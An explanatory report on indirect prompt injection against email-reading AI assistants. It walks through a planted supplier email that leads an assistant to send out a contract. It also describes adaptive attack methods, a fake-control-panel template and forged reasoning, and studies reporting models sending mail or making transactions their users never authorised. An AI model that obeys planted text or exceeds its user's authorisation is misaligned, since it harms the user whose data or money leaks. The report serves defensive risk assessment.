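# When email-connected AI assistants are unsuitable for sensitive and safety-critical work

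## How an email can take control of an AI assistant

An email-connected assistant is a language-model system that can read a user's mailbox. Many can also search files, send messages or operate other software on the user's behalf. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer such assistants. Google began extending its Gmail Live assistant to business accounts in the United States in October 2026. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) describes its voice interface, which pulls details from several email threads at once.

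Anyone who knows an email address can send text to an assistant that reads its mailbox, and can word the message so that the assistant leaks data or takes an action its user never asked for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Defences lower the chance that it works, but *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

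### From mailbox to model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, one at a time. It produces answers, summaries and commands to other software all in this way. The text it predicts from is called its context. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as a single continuous stream that contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the model's own working notes. Labels in the stream mark the source of each part.

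When someone types a request into Microsoft 365 Copilot, ordinary software looks up emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open, adds text from them to the request, and sends the enlarged prompt to the model. Microsoft calls this step grounding.

To do anything beyond writing text, the model produces a tool call: a piece of output in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments, for instance "send email" with a recipient, a subject and a body. The surrounding software reads the call and runs the function. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, write the process down as a loop. At step *t* the context is

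H_t = (T, A_1 … A_(t−1), O_1 … O_(t−1)),

where T is the user's task, the A's are the model's earlier actions and the O's are the observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model produces the next action from H_t, the software runs any tool calls in it, the results join the context, and the loop repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call. An outside attacker cannot touch T. But the attacker can write part of an O, simply by sending an email, and every later action depends on the whole of H_t.

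### Three grades of assistant

How much harm a planted message can do depends on what the assistant can reach. It helps to sort assistants into three grades.

A *summarising assistant* can only read messages and write a digest, but a planted message can still falsify that digest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST (2025)) lists demonstrations in which injected text made a model misreport its sources or omit some of them. A falsified digest does harm only if someone believes it. The risk is minor when the digest covers a newsletter, but serious when an on-call engineer reads the digest and never opens the alarm message.

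A *searching assistant* also looks through old mail, chats and private files. Copilot is one when it has access to work data. According to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt?*, that access is on by default for users with the add-on licence. The assistant's context can then hold both a stranger's text and the company's secrets. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison writes that three things together make theft possible: private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text that someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered), and a way to communicate with the outside. A searching assistant that cannot send mail may still leak data. NIST describes attacks in which the model requests a web address that belongs to the attacker and contains the private data.

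An *acting assistant* sends messages, makes payments, or changes records. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork drafts and sends email, manages calendars and files, and can run on a schedule. It needs approval before making payments or sending messages, but Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* notes that it may collect approvals for a scheduled task at setup so that the task can run unattended later. In contrast, TechRadar reported in August 2026, in *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'*, that Anthropic's Claude can write and send Gmail messages without asking permission. An acting assistant can also do harm without stealing anything, so Willison welcomed a proposal from Meta to add "changing state" to the list of dangerous powers.

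The same product can be a searching assistant in one company and an acting assistant in another, so its name alone does not determine its grade. The Outlook connection for ChatGPT can search a mailbox and return the full text of messages, and with the right permissions it can also send mail. OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* explains that administrators enable read and write actions for their own workspace.

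### A supplier's message, step by step

Suppose Marta buys castings for a pump manufacturer and uses an AI assistant that can act on her emails. An attacker breaks into a supplier's email account and uses it to send her a routine note about a delivery date. Halfway down, in the same businesslike tone, the attacker adds that the framework agreement authorizes her email assistant to send the current signed contract to the supplier's auditors, and gives their own address as the auditors'.

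1. Marta asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. Her request enters the context.
2. The model produces a tool call that fetches unread messages. The mail software returns fourteen of them, and their full text joins the context, planted sentence included.
3. The model predicts what should come next. Its context holds Marta's request and also a sentence about sending a contract. It produces a call to search her files for the contract.
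4. The file store checks whether Marta may open the contract. She may, and the contract joins the context.
5. The model produces a call that emails the contract to the "auditors". The mail server checks whether Marta's account may send mail. It may.
6. The model writes the summary, which mentions the new delivery date. Marta reads it and gets on with her day.

A conventional program would have diverged from this sequence at step 3. A conventional mail-digest script stores each message in a variable and copies some of it into a report. The programmer fixed the order of operations in advance, and no wording in a message can add an operation.

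Prompt injection is often compared to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them as part of its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database cannot interpret the text as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

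Ye and colleagues tested whether models rely on the labels that mark who wrote each part of the context. They built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates which label the model has in effect attached to a piece of text. To make sure the probe learned only the effect of the labels, they trained it on identical passages wrapped in each label in turn. In a conversation about gardening, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as "my reasoning" under the correct labels, 83% with the labels removed, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in the label for user text. The score depended on the writing style and hardly at all on the label. The same measure also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe found the least confusion to 70% where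 it found the most.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a situation similar to Marta's. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair identical except for one clause. In a pair about a supplier agreement, one email claims that the recipient's assistant already has authorisation to send an acknowledgement, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. When the user had authorised only reading tasks, such as a summary, the assistant should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The gap is small, so the false claim had little effect. The main problem was that the model did not keep to the reading task its user had requested. A version with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. Sending an acknowledgement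 is much less serious than signing a contract, and newer models may behave differently, so these figures are better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often it would occur in a current product.

He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need a function the user's request does not call for from attacks that only change the details of a call the user has authorised. The attack on Marta was the first kind, because summarising mail does not require sending any. Software that withheld the "send" function during summaries would have blocked the theft. If she had instead asked the assistant to send the contract to the supplier, the attacker would have needed only to change the address, and withholding functions would not have helped.

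### Jailbreaks, phishing and plain mistakes

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will later retrieve it. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They named email as a way to deliver the text, and assistants that read and send mail as targets. According to NIST, the attack works because these models "combine the data and instruction channels".

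People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules, for example to get instructions for making a drug. Willison (2024) distinguishes them by whether an application combines trusted and untrusted text; if it does not, there is no prompt injection. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces this test. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user, and NIST observes that in many cases the user is the one harmed. An employer can discipline staff who jailbreak the company's assistant, but its staff policies do not bind an outsider like the person who wrote to Marta.

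Ordinary phishing requires a person to believe a message and then click, reply or pay. Marta did none of these, and she did not need to open the supplier's note. The two kinds of attack can overlap, though. An attacker can use a hijacked assistant to do the phishing. NIST cites a demonstration in which planted text made a chatbot coax a user into revealing their name, which the chatbot then passed on. Some messages would also fool a clerk and an assistant in the same way. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an emailed refund request that says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command for a filter to find, but the claim may be false, and the assistant has no means of checking it.

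An assistant can also do harm by mistake, without any attack. Microsoft warns Cowork users that the assistant may make mistakes or "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions", and the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man likewise warns of an assistant that "is tricked or makes a mistake". The outcomes can look identical. An assistant could send Marta's contract to the wrong firm simply because two suppliers have similar names. Nobody plans that kind of mistake, but an attacker picks the contract worth stealing and can reword the message after each failure. An error rate measured on ordinary mail, however low, is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant will perform against an attacker.

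### The confused deputy

Long before language models, computer security had a name for a component in the assistant's position, the "confused deputy." In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the company's bills.

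The compiler altered that file for the customer, using a right that the customer did not have. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to separate the authority each had given it. A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its authority for them.

Marta's assistant fits the description because it holds her permissions, which the attacker lacks. Microsoft stresses that Copilot reaches only data that the signed-in user may access. This rule usefully stops Marta from using Copilot to read files she isn't allowed to open, but it would not have stopped the theft, because the attacker needed only what Marta could open or do herself.

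Hardy's solution was for the customer to give the compiler a direct reference that both identifies the output file and grants permission to write to it, so that the compiler never uses its own permission to carry out a customer's request. This works because the compiler's code can keep the customer's reference separate from its own. David C argues that a language model cannot do the same with the text in its context, and calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, since they cannot count on preventing it. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

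Residual risk is the likelihood and harm of manipulation that remain once every defence is in place. A firm might accept this risk for newsletters and meeting requests. But mailboxes also carry classified files, lawyers' correspondence with clients, changes to suppliers' bank details and instructions to plant operators. For which kinds of work is the risk too great?

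## How much risk remains after the defences

To answer that, a firm needs a rough estimate of the residual risk. Suppose attackers try N times a year to make an assistant do one particular thing, such as email out a contract. If each attempt has a chance p of getting past every defence, and each success costs the firm H, then the residual risk for that goal is N × p × H a year. The total residual risk is the sum of these figures for every goal an attacker might have.

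A firm can estimate H from what its mailbox contains, but it can only guess at N because it never notices most failed attempts. Security tests give evidence about p, but testers report the results in several ways that are easy to confuse. The success rate per attempt is the share of single attacks that reach the attacker's goal. The success rate within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attacks reaches it. Testers can measure either rate on the model alone or on the whole product, including the vendor's filters and other safeguards. Two of these figures for the same model can differ by more than a factor of ten.

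### From one attempt to a hundred

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests the security of AI systems. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred.

If every attempt had the same chance p, regardless of what happened before, an attacker would fail k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success would be

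P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, and the gap widens with more attempts.

The most likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over scenarios that vary widely. If attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success, the average for a single attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The formula then gives 34% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit about as well, because three numbers are too few to determine how the risk is spread. Repeated attacks may also be so similar that a tenth is unlikely to succeed after nine have failed.

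Whether 63% is better news than 99% for a firm depends on which scenario it is in. In this example, a run of a hundred attempts on one of the breakable scenarios succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. A firm can't tell from the average whether its own assistant is in that group. An attacker can also look for the weak scenarios by changing the pretext or asking for something else.

### The 2026 figures

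Newer models do much better. The security technologist Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for its own and several competitors' models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Both companies used attacks from Gray Swan and gave the attacker up to 15 attempts.

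| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's test | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores, probably because the companies used different sets of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks. According to TechFeed, Anthropic used 1,130 across 28 scenarios. So Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable. Reducing Astra's figure in the same proportion as Sol's gives a rough estimate of 6.3%, which would still be about three times Opus 5's figure.

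The 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 also can't be compared directly to measure a year's progress, because the first is for 100 attempts and the second for 15. TechFeed adds that the newer benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder because both took the same test. The attack success rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0% within 15 attempts, and from 0.5% to 0.2% on a single attempt. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

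An attacker who can send email for free has no reason to stop at fifteen attempts. After a hundred, the attack success rate against Opus 5 would still be 2.0% if the first fifteen had already found every weak scenario. It would be about 13% if each further batch of fifteen did as well as the first. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

These scores date from July and September 2026, and both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of OpenAI's main findings was that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse, which led the company to adjust what the models refuse. Jailbreaking is a different weakness from prompt injection, but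 the regression shows that robustness can fall between releases, so a buyer should look for the score for the exact model on offer. For Fable 5.2, prompt injection is covered in section 5.2 of Anthropic's card, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What safeguards around the model add

A vendor can add safeguards that screen a model's incoming text or stop suspicious actions. Their benefit varies enormously with the task. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of one of Anthropic's system cards, compares attacks on models operating a web browser with and without safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards cut the share of test scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 80.41% (119 of 148) to 7.43% (11 of 148). For Mythos Preview, a later model, the rate was 0.68% (one scenario) without safeguards and zero with them.

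VentureBeat reports that safeguards helped much less when the same Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an assistant that uses webmail through a graphical interface.

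By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had a test result in which no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is a large improvement on Opus 4.6. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 2% of such scenarios, for a statistical reason explained in the discussion of the public email challenge below.

Some safeguards are only instructions to the model. OpenAI gives Astra a written confirmation policy that lists when it must stop and ask the user, for example before certain messages or purchases. The company tested the policy in simulated workplace applications, including email, using ambiguous requests and easily confused files. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For Astra, it cut them from 6.8% to 4.3%, but Astra sent data where it should not about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without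 it (4.3%). OpenAI designed these tasks to invite mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. The rates mainly measure the model's own mistakes, and attackers add further risk.

### People as attackers

Gray Swan collects many of its attacks by holding competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one that the company designed with AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made more than 272,000 attempts, all of them indirect injections, on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer.

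An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user. This criterion is stricter than those in most tests, and it suits email well. In the last section's example, Marta lost the contract partly because her summary didn't show that anything had happened.

The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. They succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the most capable models at the time. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust, but across developers capability did not reliably predict robustness.

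Single attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, about nine times the rate in the competition. The rates differ because the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy first ones, and required concealment, while the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong. A per-attempt rate therefore depends as much on the attacker as on the model.

Dziemian argues that even 0.5% is too high, because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That overstates the problem somewhat: the 0.5% is a share of attacks, and most of the messages in a mailbox are not attacks. Three other findings from the competition are more worrying:

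- Participants kept breaking models at a roughly constant rate until the end. If they had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer, unless the attackers were improving just as fast.
- One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models with little change. It told the agent that it was in a simulated environment and presented a fake control panel, so that the planted text looked like commands from the system.
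- Gray Swan re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had broken weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

An attacker can develop a message against one model and then send it to a firm that uses another. Counting the emails a firm receives may therefore understate the number of attempts, since a single email may follow hundreds of failed versions tested elsewhere.

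Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that broke their own models, so that they can train against them, and holds some data back to keep its later tests valid. This is sensible, and the training probably explains part of the improvement in 2026. But a model trained on earlier attacks may score better on a later benchmark than it would against an attacker using a new method.

### Attacks designed for the defence

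A fixed list of attacks, however strong, is a limited test of a defence because nobody wrote the attacks with that defence in mind. Real attackers can study the defence and change their approach until they get past it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each defence's design. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some attacks used gradient descent, which calculates how small changes to the text would shift the model's output. Others used reinforcement learning, in which the attacking program earns a reward when it succeeds, or random search, which keeps the variations that work best. People also looked for weaknesses by hand. The researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of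 the time, although the developers of most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

The 90% figure is a poor forecast for a typical mailbox, because the researchers put in far more effort than an ordinary criminal would. Gradient descent also normally requires access to a model's internal numbers, which a stranger writing to a commercial assistant does not have. These points give less support to the original near-zero figures, because random search and human ingenuity require only the ability to try a message and see the result. For work that would attract a well-funded attacker, a vendor's low score on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence of safety.

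OpenAI has since automated the adaptive attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models and keeps for internal use. GPT-Red writes a prompt, observes how its target responds and tries again. During training, it attacked a group of defending models across many realistic scenarios. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid attack, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

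OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers against GPT-5.1 on a copy of a Gray Swan arena, using scenarios that GPT-Red had not been trained on. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Anyone relying on the human result alone would have thought the other 87% were safe, although GPT-Red succeeded in most of those too.

GPT-Red also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It first practised on a simulation, where it could see the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. Attackers can practise on email assistants too, because many are sold to the public. Blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages therefore does little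 to limit an attacker's total attempts.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and later models. One type of attack, "Fake Chain-of-Thought", imitates the model's own reasoning, which Ye and colleagues found models identify more by style than by label. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious text, but on 3.77% of its indirect ones. The indirect rate, about 75 times higher, is the relevant one for email. Astra reduced the indirect rate to 0.21%.

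The results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 give reason to doubt that this carries over fully to attackers other than GPT-Red. Against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, Luna failed 2.94% of the time, Terra 3.32% and Sol 3.77%. On Anthropic's Gray Swan test the order was reversed, and Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol. Astra's results show a similar gap. If its 0.21% failure rate against GPT-Red applied to every attempt independently, at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed 3.1% of the time, but with Gray Swan's attacks the figure was 8.5%. Sol's figure on that test was 27.0%, so OpenAI's training clearly helped against both kinds of attack, but it helped most against GPT-Red, which supplied the training.

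### Six thousand failed emails

In one 2026 test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract secrets from an AI assistant by email, and nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*). The assistant ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions were never to reveal credentials, run commands, change its own files or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use and got his Google account suspended for receiving too much mail.

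Zero successes do not mean that the success rate is zero. If each attempt has the same chance p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 6,000 failed attempts and no successes, one can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3/6,000, or 0.05%. The 129 browser scenarios in which Opus 5 never failed give a much weaker limit of 3/129, about 2.3%.

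Even at a 0.05% success rate, a firm that faced 2,000 attempts a year should expect one to succeed each year.

The limit also holds only if the attempts were independent, and they probably were not. Two thousand people sent about three emails each, and many must have tried the same well-known tricks. Counting each person as one attempt raises the limit to 0.15%.

A bigger difficulty is that the rule applies only to attackers like those who took part. They were volunteers, and most presumably gave up after a few tries. In Anthropic's test of graphical interfaces, a single attack on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. That test used a different task and stronger attacks, so it does not show that Irarrázaval's assistant was weak. But no number of failed attempts by amateurs can rule out success by an expert. Irarrázaval's assistant also had an easier job than most,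 since it could refuse to send out anything an email asked for. If Marta's assistant did the same, it could not forward a drawing that a supplier had asked for.

Willison takes the challenge as a sign that developers' training of their models has made these attacks much harder. He still advises against deploying an assistant where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

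## Whether the risk can be removed altogether

Willison's advice assumes that some risk will always remain, and two arguments support that assumption. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases its argument on how language models work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base theirs on what a sender can claim in an email, and their argument would apply even to a model that never treated an email as an instruction.

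### The comparison with databases

David C set out the NCSC's argument in December 2025. It has three steps:

1. Parameterised queries can stop SQL injection because a database engine processes instructions and data differently.
2. A language model processes all text in the same way, by predicting the next token.
3. A language model therefore has no boundary for a similar fix to enforce, and prompt injection may never go away.

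SQL injection has a known fix, but many websites still lacked protection in the 2010s. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of such attacks in that decade.

The second step is too strong as stated. Using a probe, Ye and colleagues found that models do estimate who wrote each passage, though mainly from its style. When the researchers planted forged reasoning that imitated a model's own, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Rewording the same argument to remove the imitation reduced the rate to 10%. So models do treat different kinds of text differently, but they rely on a cue that any attacker can copy.

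Attackers can sometimes forge the official markers between speakers too. The software that turns text into tokens may convert an imitation typed in an email into the real marker. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) describes a change to that software that makes this forgery impossible. In one of its tests, however, the real marker added only 7.1 percentage points to the attack's success rate, while text that looked like a marker added 30.4.

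### Building a boundary into the model

The third step assumes that models will continue to lack a boundary between instructions and data, and several research groups are trying to add one. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave each token one numerical representation when it appears in instructions and a rotated version when it appears in data. Averaged across models, this cut attack success from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) labelled every token by its source and trained the model to give outside text less influence. Attacks almost never succeeded on their four test sets.

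In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea against stronger attackers. A model contains many "attention heads", each of which sets how much weight earlier tokens get when the model produces the next one. The researchers added a gate to each head that multiplies the weight of untrusted tokens by a learned factor between 0 and 1. They then trained another model to write attacks. Its best success rate against the open model GPT-OSS-20B was 97% without the gates and 10% with them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate fell from 99% to 1%. But an attack with full access to the protected GPT-OSS model's internals still reached a 50% success rate, using about three times as much computation as it needed without the gates.

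Designers can weaken an email's influence on an assistant's output but cannot remove it completely. Unlike a database, which can store a customer's comment without interpreting it, an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical version of the NCSC's argument. Suppose an observer sees one of a model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

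P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. With TV at 0.98, even the best observer is wrong 1% of the time. The authors conclude that a model which mixes both kinds of text in one stream cannot guarantee perfect protection. For the model's deeper layers, though, they assume the overlap rather than prove it. They also exclude models with hard internal barriers and systems in which outside software decides which tools may run.

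A filter in front of the model has a different limit. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers filters that rewrite harmful prompts and leave harmless ones unchanged. A harmless message can be changed gradually into a harmful one, and if the filter always gives similar messages similar rewrites, it must also leave a message exactly on the border unchanged. The proof was checked by computer, but it has little bearing on most mail filters because it does not cover filters that reject some messages outright. Such a filter can block one message and pass a nearly identical one.

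The NCSC's argument therefore holds for standard models today. It does not rule out someone eventually building a firm enough boundary, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" that there will never be a fix like the one for SQL injection.

### An approval that may be false

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that even a firm boundary would not be enough. In their example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and claims that the department head approved it, which may or may not be true. An assistant that ignored every claim in an email would also ignore genuine approvals.

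They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by Helen Nissenbaum. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its setting: a doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory from disclosures to actions. Each norm has five parameters, which might apply to the refund as follows:

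- **Sender:** who makes the request. Here it is an employee, or someone using the employee's account.
- **Receiver:** who gets the result. Here it is whoever owns the bank account that receives the refund.
- **Subject:** whose data or interests are at stake. The refund involves the employee's travel records and the employer's money.
- **Information type:** what the assistant would disclose or do. Here it would pay travel costs.
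- **Transmission principle:** the authority for doing it, which here is the department head's approval.

Every detail could be genuine except the approval. From such cases, the argument runs:

1. An attacker can give a false value for any parameter, chosen so that the action would be proper if the value were true.
2. At the moment of decision, the assistant may have no evidence that distinguishes the false claim from a true one.
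3. It must then treat both claims alike.
4. A rule that lets the honest request through also lets the attack through, and a rule that stops the attack also stops the honest request.

An attacker can also try to sway the assistant's judgement without tampering with the facts, for instance by saying that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave.

The paper calls its impossibility argument informal, but it proves the step from 2 to 4. If the assistant acts on a certain email with probability *p*, it carries out the attack with probability *p* when the claim is false, and blocks an honest request with probability 1 − *p* when the claim is true. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. But the proof assumes the assistant cannot tell the two situations apart. Whether such situations arise depends on what a particular assistant can check.

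A firm can also choose *p* = 0 by never letting the assistant pay a refund based on an email alone. The assistant is then safe from this attack, and honest claims can go to a clerk. Suppose a firm receives 300 genuine claims a year and two forged ones for $2,000 each. Paying every claim loses $4,000 to the forgeries. If a clerk can check each claim for $5, checking all 302 costs $1,510. Removing the risk therefore costs money, but the cost may be quite low when a blocked request is only delayed.

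### How well false claims work

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian first tested whether detectors could spot false claims of authority. They ran two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, an injection detector, on all 8,400 emails in the pairs described earlier. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless email. The two versions scored 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

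This test was deliberately hard because the emails in each pair differed by only one clause, and whether the assistant should reply depended on the user's request, which the detectors never saw. The detectors may still catch cruder attacks. But OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) also warns that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In one example, an email claimed the assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles, and the attack worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests.

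Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to attack an email assistant running on the same model. The attacker had to get the assistant to send an email the user had not authorised. The attacker could see the assistant's standing instructions and received feedback after each failure. It had three runs at each scenario, with up to 15 attempts per run. It succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. The best attacks also worked unchanged on other models, including GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%).

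The 96.7% success rate probably overstates the danger to a carefully configured assistant. The target had instructions to send mail without asking the user whenever that seemed appropriate, and any email it sent counted as a successful attack, even if the email was harmless. Still, the same model looked almost immune when the attacker could not revise the emails.

Some failures occurred without an attacker. In another experiment, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised with an unauthorised request to write to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Vague instructions therefore cause part of the problem, and a firm can fix them.

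### Better models

Results for newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI show that attacks are succeeding less and less often. These gains reduce the residual risk, and they may continue. They don't refute either argument, however, because both concern guarantees. A guarantee has to cover every message an attacker could send, including those nobody has tried yet, and tests can cover only a sample of them.

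### Checking claims through a second channel

A more direct objection is that software can check many claims. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, the attacker's most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. A mail server could check whether that message is in the user's sent mail. The researchers accept that reliable verification removes the ambiguity, but reply that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each check covers only some of them.

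That reply is strongest for an assistant that can do almost anything. When an assistant can take only a few kinds of action, the firm can check the action and ignore the reasons given for it. For example, the firm can check whether the finance system has a record of an approval and disregard any excuse for a missing one.

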